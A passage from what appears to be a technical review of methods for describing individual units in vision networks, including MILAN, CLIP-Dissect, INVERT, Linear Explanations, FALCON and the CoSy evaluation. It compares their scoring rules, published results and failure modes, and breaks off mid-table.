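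Newer segmenters also don't have to assign a word to every pixel. SAM 3 takes one concept at a time and, as *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) describes, returns a mask and a confidence that the concept is in the picture. If the confidence is too low, the mask can stay empty, so a cat wouldn't have to be labeled "dog". Masks for different words can also overlap. *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026) gives the example of "person" and "rider", which compete for the same pixels in older segmenters but not in SAM 3. A single list could then include both "animal" and "cat", and AND would again be useful within it.

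The results still depend on wording and level of detail. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports that SAM 3 outlined objects when given a bare name like "aeroplane" but returned no masks for "a photo of a ..." on any test picture. A researcher who saw no masks might wrongly conclude that the concept was absent. *Retrieve and Segment* (2026) found that the earlier SAM 2.1 follows the edges of objects well but sometimes merges different things into one region or splits one object into several. No one appears to have published unit labels based on SAM 3's masks, so it is unclear how many of the disagreements in the highest activation range they would resolve.

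## Generating a free-text description for each unit

A captioning model takes the image regions where a unit fires and produces a phrase. Unlike an open-vocabulary segmenter, it doesn't need a list of words, so it could describe the vertical rails for which Broden has no word. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced one such system, MILAN ("mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons"), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*.

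### How MILAN chooses a phrase

MILAN starts from an exemplar set, a few image regions that stand in for the unit's whole behaviour. It takes the 15 images that activate the unit most and marks the pixels where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile. The later steps use no other information about the unit:

1. A captioner estimates $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person who saw the exemplar set $E$ would write the description $d$. A separate ImageNet classifier first converts each marked region into features from five of its layers, so that both textures and objects are represented. The captioner then builds a phrase from these features word by word.
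2. A language model estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ about any unit at all. It has no access to the images.
3. Beam search through the captioner's possible phrases produces 50 likely candidates.
4. MILAN ranks the 50 candidates by the following score and returns the best one:

$$\mathrm{score}(d)=\log p(d\mid E)-0.2\,\log p(d)$$

The second term favors phrases that people rarely use. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.2, the score would be the pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the phrase is given the regions than without them. Hernandez and colleagues use the lower weight because the full penalty also discourages ordinary words such as "the" and leads to clumsy phrases.

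Suppose that a unit fires on grass near animals, and that the two models give these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Phrase | Probability given the regions | Probability for any unit | Log of the first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green things" | 0.10 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −1.70 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.06 | 0.0005 | −2.81 | −1.29 |

The captioner alone would choose "green things". The second term reverses the order because "grass near animals" is a hundred times rarer. With a weight of 0.2, a phrase that much rarer scores higher as long as the captioner gives it at least 40% of the probability of "green things".

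Hernandez and colleagues describe a real unit that fires on grass near animals but not on other grass. Free text can express this relation, which AND, OR and NOT can't.

### The human descriptions behind MILAN

Both models learned from MILANNOTATIONS, a collection that covers 20,000 units in seven networks, including the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-152, the image generator BigGAN, and the vision transformer DINO. Three online workers described each unit from its 15 marked regions, usually in about 30 seconds.

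Workers had to summarise everything in the marked regions in one sentence, and the instructions noted that the regions might show one thing or several. The instructions did not cover regions with nothing in common, so a worker could either list their contents or find a phrase general enough to cover them. Every unit in MILANNOTATIONS has three descriptions, whereas people in the 2017 study of network dissection could describe only 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's conv5.

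Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how well the workers agreed with each other. BERTScore uses a language model's representations of words to match each word in one text with the most similar word in the other. Average agreement ranged from 0.17 for a ResNet-152 to 0.27 for an AlexNet, both trained on the scene dataset Places365.

Agreement between workers can be low even when a unit's regions share a property. For one ResNet-152 unit, the three workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may be accurate, but only the second names a property that the regions share, and Broden doesn't list that property. High agreement can also be misleading. Another unit got "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". These descriptions have many words in common, but the first and third just list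 unrelated things.

### Agreement with people on new networks

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on all but one network and compared its descriptions of the remaining network with the workers' descriptions. They did the same for single labels from network dissection and for formulas of up to three concepts. The table also shows the captioner without the second term, and how well the workers agreed with each other:

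| Held-out network | Formulas | Network dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN | Workers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

It seems odd that MILAN agrees with the workers more than the workers agree with each other. One possible reason is that Hernandez and colleagues kept the best match among the three human descriptions, which would give MILAN three chances, but they don't say how they combined the descriptions. Another is that MILAN writes short, common phrases, averaging 2.7 words compared with 4.5 for the workers, and these are more likely to resemble what anyone wrote.

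MILAN also has a small vocabulary for a system that writes free text. Across about 51,600 test descriptions, it used 1,002 different words, fewer than the 1,197 concepts in Broden or the about 4,600 words the workers used. Its advantage over a fixed list therefore comes less from the size of its vocabulary than from which words it has and how it combines them, as in "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

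In a footnote, Hernandez and colleagues give two reasons for the formulas' low scores, which were worse than those of single labels. Network dissection used several segmentation models with a large vocabulary, while the formula search used a fixed dataset with a smaller one. Formulas also tend to be complex, which lowers their precision, the share of a label that matches something in the human description.

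BERTScore's treatment of logical notation probably matters as well. If a worker writes "bridges over water" and the search returns "river OR bridge OR rope bridge", the meanings are close, but BERTScore counts each OR as a word to be matched, and nothing in the worker's phrase resembles it. NOT is also a problem, because "NOT blue" can match a description of blue things. The formulas also came from ADE20K pictures, while network dissection used the same kind of exemplar set as MILAN, so some formulas may describe how a unit behaves on pictures that the workers never saw. A fair comparison would have to use the same pictures and rewrite each formula as an ordinary phrase. The existing scores are little evidence that formulas describe units worse than single words do.

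A high score isn't strong evidence for a description either. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, compared several methods with the human descriptions of 103 ResNet-152 units. They chose units that at least two of the three workers had described similarly. On all three measures of text similarity they tried, giving every unit the label "depictions" scored higher on average than MILAN, CLIP-Dissect (which matches units to words with CLIP) and their own method. They concluded that the human descriptions are too noisy to serve as ground truth. Because a label that contains no information about a unit can score highest on this test, agreement with the workers doesn't show whether a unit has been explained.

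Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) faced a related problem with DeViL, which translates a vision network's internal features into a prompt for a language model. They designed it to describe what a layer represents at one position in one picture, such as "pizza on a wooden table" in the last layer and "a plate of food at the table" in an earlier one. To describe units instead, they trained it on MILANNOTATIONS and averaged over each unit's 15 masked images.

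DeViL's average BERTScore was 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN and 0.381 for ClipCap, a general-purpose captioner. DeViL beat ClipCap more clearly on other text measures, but ClipCap's BERTScore still suggests that the test mostly measures how well a system captions the marked regions, rather than whether the unit detects what the caption mentions.

An experiment that changes the network is more informative. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of ten classes, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test pictures with random class names. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while deleting units without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point. They used the test pictures to choose how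 many units to delete, but the gain was still 3.1 points when they chose without them. MILAN's labels therefore identified a group of units involved in reading text, though this doesn't show that each label in the group was right.

### What happens to the unexplained units

In one AlexNet listing, network dissection left 157 of 256 units without a label. MILAN would label all 256, because it always picks the top-ranked of its 50 candidate descriptions. Even a unit with no clear concept would get a label, probably a vague or wrong one, so labelling every unit isn't evidence that the 157 units' concepts were missing from network dissection's dictionary.

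MILAN's published failures include both kinds. It described a BigGAN unit as "similar color patterns", which is about as informative as a default label, while a worker described the unit as "sea life". It gave the description "noodle dishes" to an AlexNet unit that responds to brass instruments. The worker described that unit as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", so it may be polysemantic, and "brass instruments" might be too narrow as well. In a third case, the marked regions showed a crowd, but MILAN wrote "athletes", which describes the surroundings.

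Bai and colleagues' method, Describe-and-Dissect, has similar failures. They report that it gives a generic label such as "patterned items" when a unit is polysemantic or uninterpretable. Specific labels can also be uninformative. When they applied the method to a network that classifies satellite pictures of land, it labelled about 42% of the units in one layer "fishing". Deleting all of these units did not change the accuracy for any of the ten classes. Perhaps many of them never activate. Their "most activating" pictures would then be arbitrary and could be the same for every unit, which would explain why so many got the same label.

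Another experiment by Bai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many units have no clear meaning. Volunteers rated descriptions of 200 units in a ResNet-50. With two evaluations per unit, there should have been 400 evaluations, but they report only 276 after excluding units that the raters found uninterpretable. If nothing else reduced the number, raters found the unit uninterpretable in 31% of evaluations, even though the method had produced a description for every unit.

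MILAN sometimes labels a unit "Nothing". In one example from Bai and colleagues, the other methods labelled the same unit "darkness", "black" and "dark-themed imagery", so "Nothing" probably describes dark, empty regions rather than meaning that the regions have nothing in common.

Letting MILAN abstain wouldn't be hard, since it already computes the two probabilities needed. In the invented example, the regions make "grass near animals" 120 times more likely than usual, but "green things" only twice as likely. If the best phrase for a unit had a ratio near 2, a researcher could report the unit as unexplained. To set the cut-off, the researcher could run MILAN on false exemplar sets, each made of regions from 15 different units, and see what ratios it gives when there is no single unit to describe. The cut-off would catch vague labels more reliably than confident mistakes such as "noodle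 dishes".

### What fifteen regions leave out

An exemplar set contains only pictures on which the unit fires strongly. If all 15 regions show dogs on grass, the unit might detect dogs, grass, or dogs on grass. Distinguishing these requires testing the unit on pictures of dogs indoors and of empty lawns. MILAN's second term doesn't help, because it compares a phrase with other phrases, not with pictures on which the unit is inactive. Similarly, in the example of grass near animals, the regions can show that animals are nearby, but not that the unit is inactive on other grass.

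A small set can also miss part of what a polysemantic unit detects. Suppose a second concept accounts for a tenth of a unit's strong activations. If the 15 regions were a random sample of those activations, about one set in five would contain no example of it. Real exemplar sets are worse because they take only the strongest activations, so a concept that activates the unit slightly less may never appear. For example, Oikarinen and Weng found snow and dog-like animals at different activation levels of one unit, whose top 15 images could easily all show snow.

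A unit's top 15 images also depend on the ranking method. A convolutional unit has a map of activations for each image, and Bai and colleagues note that ranking by the map's average gives different images from ranking by its maximum. They use the average, while MILANNOTATIONS uses the maximum. Two methods can therefore give a unit different labels because they started from different images. The choice of probing dataset has the same effect, as it does in network dissection.

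### Describers built on language models

Later methods mostly replace MILAN's specially trained captioner with general-purpose models. Describe-and-Dissect works in three steps:

1. It collects the pictures that activate the unit most, along with crops of their most active regions, and a captioning model describes each one.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, summarises what the captions have in common and proposes five labels.
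3. An image generator makes ten pictures for each label. The method runs them through the network and chooses a label by how strongly its pictures activate the unit and how closely they resemble the original ones.

Unlike MILAN, the third step uses pictures that played no part in suggesting the labels. But this step still selects the best of the five labels, even when all five are poor. The prompt in the second step also encourages the language model to find a theme, because it specifies a label that covers most of the captions, "not necessarily all", and includes examples to imitate. In one example, four captions describe plain or patterned backgrounds, the fifth describes a white windmill with a red door, and the answer given is "multicolored textiles". The prompt therefore leads GPT-3.5 to ignore a picture that doesn't fit, which may remove noise but can also hide a polysemantic unit's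 second concept.

Bai and colleagues also tested a version that returns several labels by keeping the highest-ranked candidates and dropping near-duplicates. One unit's labels covered polka dots and metal textures, both mostly black and white. This describes the unit more fully, but every label still summarises the same mixed set of captions, because the method doesn't first sort the pictures into groups that might belong to different concepts.

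Online workers rated Describe-and-Dissect's labels for ResNet-50 units 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, 3.21 for MILAN and 3.14 for network dissection. However, the workers judged whether a label described most of the unit's ten top pictures, so a broad label could score well. The ratings also don't measure whether the unit stays inactive on other pictures that fit the label.

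MAIA gives a language model more freedom to investigate. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), MAIA can look at the pictures that activate a unit most, generate new ones and edit existing ones. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes MAIA as an agent that designs its own series of experiments. It could, for example, remove the grass from a picture of a dog and see whether the unit still fires. Such an agent could report that none of its hypotheses held up, but only if its instructions allow that answer.

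The multi-label approach is most developed in research on language models. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) traces this work to Bills and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to describe a neuron from the texts that activate it most. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to several descriptions per neuron. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and uses a language model to describe each cluster. If a neuron responds to only one concept, the five descriptions should be similar, so PRISM uses their similarity to measure how polysemantic the neuron is.

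PRISM's formal definition allows a neuron to have no description, but the method as Kopf and colleagues ran it always produces five. They also tested it on clusters of unrelated sentences. The language model should have been unable to find a common theme, but the test still produced descriptions. The best of each neuron's five had an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.85 for real clusters and 0.5 for guessing. The average over all five was only 0.54, so most of the 0.68 score's margin over guessing comes from taking the best of five attempts. A method that returns several labels therefore needs a baseline with the same number of attempts.

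The newest vision methods still return a description for every unit. *LINE* tests each concept its language model suggests on generated pictures and returns the one whose pictures activate the unit most on average. It also keeps a ranked record of every concept it tried, so a user can see whether unrelated concepts scored almost as well as the top one. Adding a minimum score would let it abstain when no concept scores high enough.

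*LINE* also reports that, on average, 25% of the concepts it found were new, missed by predefined vocabularies. This is relevant to dictionary incompleteness, but it is hard to convert into a share of unexplained units, because a new phrase can replace a listed word that already fitted fairly well. With ten rounds of suggestions, some new phrase may also score slightly higher by chance. The search starts from ImageNet's 1,000 class names, which include few words for patterns, colours or settings, so a richer fixed list might have contained many of the concepts counted as new.

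*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) shows a model up to five of a unit's top examples and asks for one short sentence, with the instruction "be specific; no hedging". A second prompt checks the sentence against other examples that activate the unit and against random ones, which gives a confidence score. The model can't abstain or give an uncertain answer, but a researcher can discard descriptions that fail the check. Those units would again count as unexplained, and their number would depend on the researcher's cut-off, as it did with network dissection.

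## Matching units to words with CLIP

Testing a long list of words against a unit and keeping the best match is simpler than having a captioning model compose a phrase, but it requires a way to judge how well any word fits any picture. CLIP does this with two networks, one for images and one for texts, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on batches of captioned pictures moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. After training, the similarity between a picture's embedding and a text's embedding measures how well the text describes the picture.

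Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used these similarities in place of human outlines. Their method has three steps:

1. CLIP scores every probing image against every word on a list, which gives one column of scores per word.
2. The same images go through the network under study. For each image, the method averages the unit's activation map into a single number, which gives one column of activations per unit.
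3. The unit's label is the word whose column is most similar to the unit's column.

The images need no labels, and changing the vocabulary means editing a text file. The method labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while MILAN took 55 minutes and network dissection more than four hours.

### Four ways to compare the columns

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Cosine similarity, the obvious choice, works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the unit. A second function, rank reorder, rearranges the unit's activations into the order of the word's CLIP scores and measures how much this changes them. A third function, WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information), multiplies the word's probabilities over the unit's 28 most activating images, so a single image that doesn't fit can make the product very small. Like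 MILAN, WPMI also discounts words that would suit any unit.

Soft WPMI, the function that Oikarinen and Weng prefer, softens this by giving each image a degree of membership in the exemplar set:

$$\mathrm{score}(t,k)=\sum_{x}\log\bigl(1-m_k(x)+m_k(x)\,p(t\mid x)\bigr)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

Here $m_k(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs to the exemplar set of unit $k$, and $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to word $t$, among all the words on the list, for that image. The first part is the logarithm of a product with one factor per image. To get $p(t)$, the method averages that product over all the units in the layer. The weight $\lambda$ is 1.

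Suppose that a unit responds to dogs and that the list has only three words (all the numbers are invented):

| Image | Membership | "dog" | "animal" | "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier on a lawn | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Terrier on a sofa | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Horse in a field | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Empty lawn | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Product of the four factors | | 0.209 | 0.254 | 0.058 |
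| Average product in the layer | | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Score | | 1.43 | 0.53 | −0.03 |

For "dog", the first factor is 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.40, or 0.46, and the others are 0.56, 0.81 and 1. "Animal" has a higher product, but it also fits many other units in the layer, so the unit's label is "dog".

The empty lawn contributes a factor of 1 for every word, so soft WPMI, like MILAN, does not count it as evidence against "grass". "Grass" scores lower only because one of the terriers is on a sofa.

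In practice, membership falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for the rest. An image that doesn't fit a word at all therefore multiplies the product by 0.002 at the top of the ranking and by 0.03 at the bottom, which lowers the word's score but doesn't rule the word out. The sizes of the activations matter only through the ranking.

### Recovering known class names

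The units in a classifier's final layer have known meanings, because each stands for one class. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the 1,000 final units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using the class names as the word list, and counted how many got the right name:

| Similarity function | CIFAR-100 images | Broden images | ImageNet validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% |
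| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% |
| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% |
| Soft WPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% |

They tuned WPMI's settings on the same final layer and may have done the same for soft WPMI, so the best figures are probably a little optimistic. But the effect of the probing images is too large for tuning to explain. With soft WPMI and the same thousand names, accuracy more than doubles from one set of images to another.

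When the list didn't include the class names, Oikarinen and Weng measured how similar each label was in meaning to the right name, using a separate language model's sentence embeddings:

| Method | Images | Words | Similarity to the class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.295 |
| MILAN | ImageNet | free text | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.395 |
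| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden | 0.420 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 3,000 common words | 0.416 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 10,000 common words | 0.470 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 common words | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | ImageNet class names | 0.975 |

With ImageNet pictures, replacing Broden's words with 20,000 common ones raises the similarity by 0.11. With the 20,000 words, replacing Broden's pictures with ImageNet's raises it by 0.13. The choice of pictures therefore matters at least as much as the vocabulary. If a unit gets a poor label from network dissection and a good one from CLIP-Dissect, the first label may be poor because Broden had few suitable pictures rather than because it lacked the word. The list of 3,000 words does no better than Broden's, although it is more than twice as long.

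Oikarinen and Weng also compared the two methods using the same pictures and words. They tested the final-layer units of a scene classifier for the 267 classes whose names are in Broden. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of these units correctly and network dissection 44%, even though only network dissection used the human labels. Some of network dissection's failures are therefore not due to its dictionary.

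CLIP-Dissect can label a unit correctly even when none of the probing images show what the unit detects. CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, yet with its images the method found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified the little blue heron unit from pictures of things such as dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably some of the same pictures score high for "little blue heron" in both CLIP and the classifier. Such a label would be hard to trust for a hidden unit, whose meaning nobody knows in advance, because a person looking at the pictures would see no heron in them.

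### Where the score calls a unit uninterpretable

Two evaluators compared CLIP-Dissect's labels for hidden-layer units with each unit's ten most activating pictures. They gave a label 1 point if it described most of the pictures, half a point if it described about half of them or was too general, and nothing otherwise. The average over 500 random units from two networks was 0.655. Online workers later rated a larger sample of labels 3.57 out of 5, only about one point above the 2.61 they gave randomly chosen words.

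CLIP-Dissect also did better in a test without raters. For each ImageNet picture, Oikarinen and Weng found the hidden unit that contributed most to the predicted class and guessed the class from that unit's label alone. CLIP-Dissect's labels gave the right class for 10.3% of pictures, compared with 3.4% for network dissection and 2.3% for MILAN. Labels that resemble class names do better on this test, but a unit for stripes or a colour shouldn't have such a label.

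Oikarinen and Weng set a cut-off of 0.16, the lowest soft WPMI score at which the passing units' labels averaged 0.75 points from the two evaluators. By this standard, 30% of the units in the ResNet-18 and 22% of those in the ResNet-50 are uninterpretable.

The cut-off separates the two groups poorly. Labels below it still averaged 0.53 points, so a label at least partly fits many of the supposedly uninterpretable units. The cut-off is also lenient. With $\lambda=1$ the score is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0.16 means the unit's product for a word is only 17% above the layer's average.

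We also can't use the 0.16 cut-off to count the units that a missing word had left unexplained, because it is calibrated for one list. Counting them would mean extending the list and seeing how many more units pass. But CLIP's probabilities for a picture add up to 1 over the whole list, so each added word lowers the probabilities of the others and changes all the scores. The layer average also depends on which other units are in the layer.

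### How open the vocabulary is

Here, "open vocabulary" means that the user can choose any list of concepts. The usual list is the 20,000 most common English words, so it leaves out phrases such as "vertical rails". Oikarinen and Weng also tried word pairs. They took the 100 best words for a unit, joined them two at a time, and scored the resulting texts with CLIP, but they give only a few examples. The pairs also lack the fixed meaning of a logical formula, since CLIP could treat "dog grass" as a dog on grass or as either a dog or grass.

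A unit can get the wrong label even when the right word is available. CLIP scores the whole picture and the method averages the whole activation map, so information about where in the picture the unit fired is lost. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, the method labelled one unit "zebra" that probably detects stripes. "Stripes" was on the list, since the method gave that label to a unit in another network. It labelled another unit "underwater" that probably detects blue, and it entirely missed a third unit's concept, a white background. Network dissection would have an advantage with the stripes unit, because the position of the activations distinguishes the stripes from the rest of the zebra.

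The method is also limited by what CLIP has learned. Oikarinen and Weng expect trouble with networks for specialised subjects such as astronomical images. If CLIP doesn't connect a word with the right pictures, the method can't select that word as a unit's label, however long the list is.

As with segmentation, a longer word list makes accidental matches more likely. Suppose each unrelated word has a 1 in 5,000 chance of fitting a unit's top images well enough to pass, independently of the others. A list of 1,000 words would produce at least one accidental match for 18% of units, and a list of 20,000 words would do so for 98%. Tests on final-layer units don't measure this risk well, because each of those units has a correct label that can outscore the accidental matches. The resampling that Yan and colleagues proposed in 2025 would be more useful for hidden units.

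### INVERT: formulas without outlines

INVERT, by Bykov and colleagues, keeps a fixed dictionary and does not use CLIP. It searches for logical formulas much as Mu and Andreas did, but *CoSy* (2024) notes that it doesn't need segmentation masks. It needs only labels showing which images contain a concept, and it ranks formulas by AUC.

On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT recovered the class names of 73% to 87% of the output units, compared with 19% to 20% for network dissection. These units produce a single number per picture and no map, so they are poorly suited to network dissection, which compares outlines. On two segmentation networks, whose output units do have maps, INVERT scored 98.8% to network dissection's 95.1% in one, and both methods scored 95.2% in the other.

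A high AUC can also be misleading when pictures carry many labels, because a formula with AND can then isolate a handful of pictures. A formula that selects exactly the three pictures that activate a unit most has an AUC of 1 and passes the usual significance test, whatever the three have in common. In the last block of a ResNet-18, with labels from ADE20K, the best single concept had an average AUC of 0.896 and the best two-concept formula 0.997, but the average IoU of those two-concept formulas was only 0.002.

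Bykov and colleagues instead see the mismatch as a weakness of IoU. They give the example of a unit whose best label is "car" by IoU and "ocean" by AUC. "Ocean" has an IoU of zero, but its pictures are among those that activate the unit most. They may be right about this unit, but the two-concept formulas had an average AUC above 0.99 in all four layers tested. AUC therefore can't be used to separate explained units from unexplained ones unless a formula has to cover some minimum share of the pictures.

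Bykov and colleagues also used INVERT for an unusually direct test of adding a missing concept. Earlier research had found that ImageNet classifiers respond to Chinese watermarks, for which ImageNet has no label. INVERT had labeled one ResNet-18 unit "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues added Chinese text to 50 random ImageNet pictures and Latin text to another 50, then included both sets as new concepts. The unit's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

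Like "shop" in the segmentation experiment, this is evidence from a single unit, but it is stronger because the hypothesis came from earlier work and the base pictures were random. The background therefore can't explain why the unit fires on them. The Latin text is a useful control because it shows that the unit doesn't respond equally to all writing. The unit is also one of the three most strongly connected to the class "carton", so the missing concept affects what the network predicts.

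### Linear Explanations: weighted sums of concepts

CLIP-Dissect gives each unit one word, based on the 100 images that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng later proposed describing a unit with a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts its activation on every image. For a ResNet-50 unit that CLIP-Dissect labels "lobster", the sum is 4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument, where each concept stands for the probability that it is in the image. The sum includes the unit's second role, wind instruments, which the single word leaves out.

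The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. SigLIP scores each concept separately, so several can be likely at once and adding one doesn't lower the others' scores. A sparse regression first ranks the concepts. The method then adds them one at a time, keeping each only if it raises the correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out images by more than 0.02. It keeps at most ten concepts per unit, but the average for ResNet-50 units was below five.

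To score the labels, a second model estimates which concepts are present in further unused images, and the result is the correlation with the unit's real activations there. The table shows the averages for the last block of the ResNet-50:

| Method | Second model from the SigLIP family | Second model from the CLIP family |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.079 |
| Network dissection | 0.124 | 0.100 |
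| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.173 |
| Linear Explanations, human labels | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.296 |

The SigLIP version has a much larger vocabulary than the human-label version, which uses ImageNet's classes and their broader categories. The SigLIP version leads by 0.085 in the first column but only 0.042 in the second, so about half of the larger lead may come from using related models to explain the units and to score the explanations.

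Another experiment separates the effect of the vocabulary from that of the source of the probabilities. With SigLIP but only the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the correlation is 0.338. Replacing human labels with SigLIP's estimates therefore accounts for roughly 0.045 of the lead and the extra words for roughly 0.039, though the split is approximate because the human labels included the broader categories. The gain from the extra words is small, but it appears on images that weren't used to choose them, so overfitting is unlikely to explain it. Some units seem to respond to things that ImageNet's class names don't cover.

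More words don't always help. The standard list has 8,438 concepts, made up of class names, Broden's labels and common nouns. A list of 20,000 common words scores lower, at 0.356. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the longer list is noisier and lacks some of the precise class names. The result shows that a list's contents matter more than its length, but not how much of the drop comes from accidental matches.

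Even the best correlation, 0.377, explains only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each unit's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this changed the network's loss. On a scale where 0 is no better than always using the unit's average and 1 is perfect, the SigLIP version scored 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect 0.022. They suspect that much of the shortfall is due to units that have no simple explanation, though weak explanations or a weak scoring model could also be responsible.

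Some units have no activity to explain. In two vision transformers, 5% and 7% of the units in the layer studied never activated on the probing images. In a third transformer, every unit in the last block was inactive, and removing the block didn't change the network's accuracy.

### FALCON: contrast with weakly activating images

FALCON, from *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023), uses the evidence that soft WPMI does not use. It starts with the pictures that strongly activate a unit and crops each to the region responsible. For each crop, CLIP finds the five closest captions in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. FALCON takes the nouns, verbs and adjectives from these captions and scores each word by how well the captions containing it match the crops, averaged over all the crops. The vocabulary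 therefore comes from the captions, and a unit can be labeled with several words.

FALCON then looks for pictures that hardly activate the target unit but produce activations similar to those of the activating pictures in all the other units in the layer. It discards any word that also comes up for these contrasting pictures. For a unit that responds to komondors, a breed of dog with a white corded coat, the first step returns "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". Other white dogs don't activate the unit, so FALCON removes "white" and "dog". This step could also remove "grass" in the earlier example if the contrasting pictures included lawns without dogs.

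The contrast helps only if the probing dataset contains the right pictures. It can also discard a word that belongs in the description, since the unit does respond to dogs, though not to all of them. The remaining words describe only what distinguishes the unit from its neighbours.

Unlike CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, FALCON leaves most units without a label. It considers a unit only if more than ten pictures activate it above a high threshold, and only about 20% of units qualify. Online workers' judgements of the top five words gave a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84, but these figures cover only the units that FALCON labelled. FALCON excludes the other 80% before trying any words, so they aren't unexplained in the sense of network dissection. Kalibhat and colleagues also found that some of the units that qualified had pictures with no apparent theme.

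For these, they looked at groups of units. In DINO, a network trained without labels, one unit activates on both mushrooms and water towers, but the pictures that strongly activate both it and a second unit have much more in common. This fits the idea that a concept can be spread over several units, in which case new words would not help explain a single unit. But a layer of 2,048 units has about 2.1 million pairs to choose from, and requiring two units to activate at once leaves fewer and more similar pictures for almost any pair. A fair test would compare the chosen pairs with random pairs that leave equally few pictures.

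## Checking labels on images they were not chosen from

Network dissection counts a unit as explained when its IoU is above 0.04, and CLIP-Dissect when its soft WPMI score is above 0.16. Neither score can be converted into the other, because IoU depends on the sizes of two sets of pixels, while soft WPMI depends on which other words are on the list and which other units are in the layer. BERTScore, the measure that Hernandez and colleagues used for MILAN, compares two pieces of text and doesn't involve the unit's activations. If one method left 60% of a layer unexplained and another left 30%, the whole difference could come from the cut-offs.

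Each method also does well on its own score, because it searches for the label that maximises that score. Before saying that one method leaves fewer units unexplained, we need to score both methods' labels in the same way, preferably on images that neither method used to choose its labels.

### Testing labels on generated pictures

*CoSy*, a test that Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets new images by generating them from the label:

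1. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes 50 pictures of whatever the label names.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary validation photographs. For each picture, the test averages the unit's activation map into one number.
3. Two scores compare the generated pictures with the controls. One is AUC, here the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control does. The other, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the gap between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the controls.

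If the generated pictures average 5 and the controls average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, the MAD is 2.

Kopf and colleagues first tried this on 50 output units in each of four ImageNet classifiers, because the correct label for an output unit is its class name. The correct name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 and a MAD between 6.5 and 13.1. The name of a random class had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49 and a MAD close to zero. The units are therefore unlikely to be responding just to the look of generated pictures, since random names would then have scored well too.

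They then compared three labelling methods on 50 random units in a late layer of each of six networks:

| Network and training data | AUC: MILAN | AUC: CLIP-Dissect | AUC: INVERT | MAD: MILAN | MAD: CLIP-Dissect | MAD: INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.08 | 4.98 | 4.62 |
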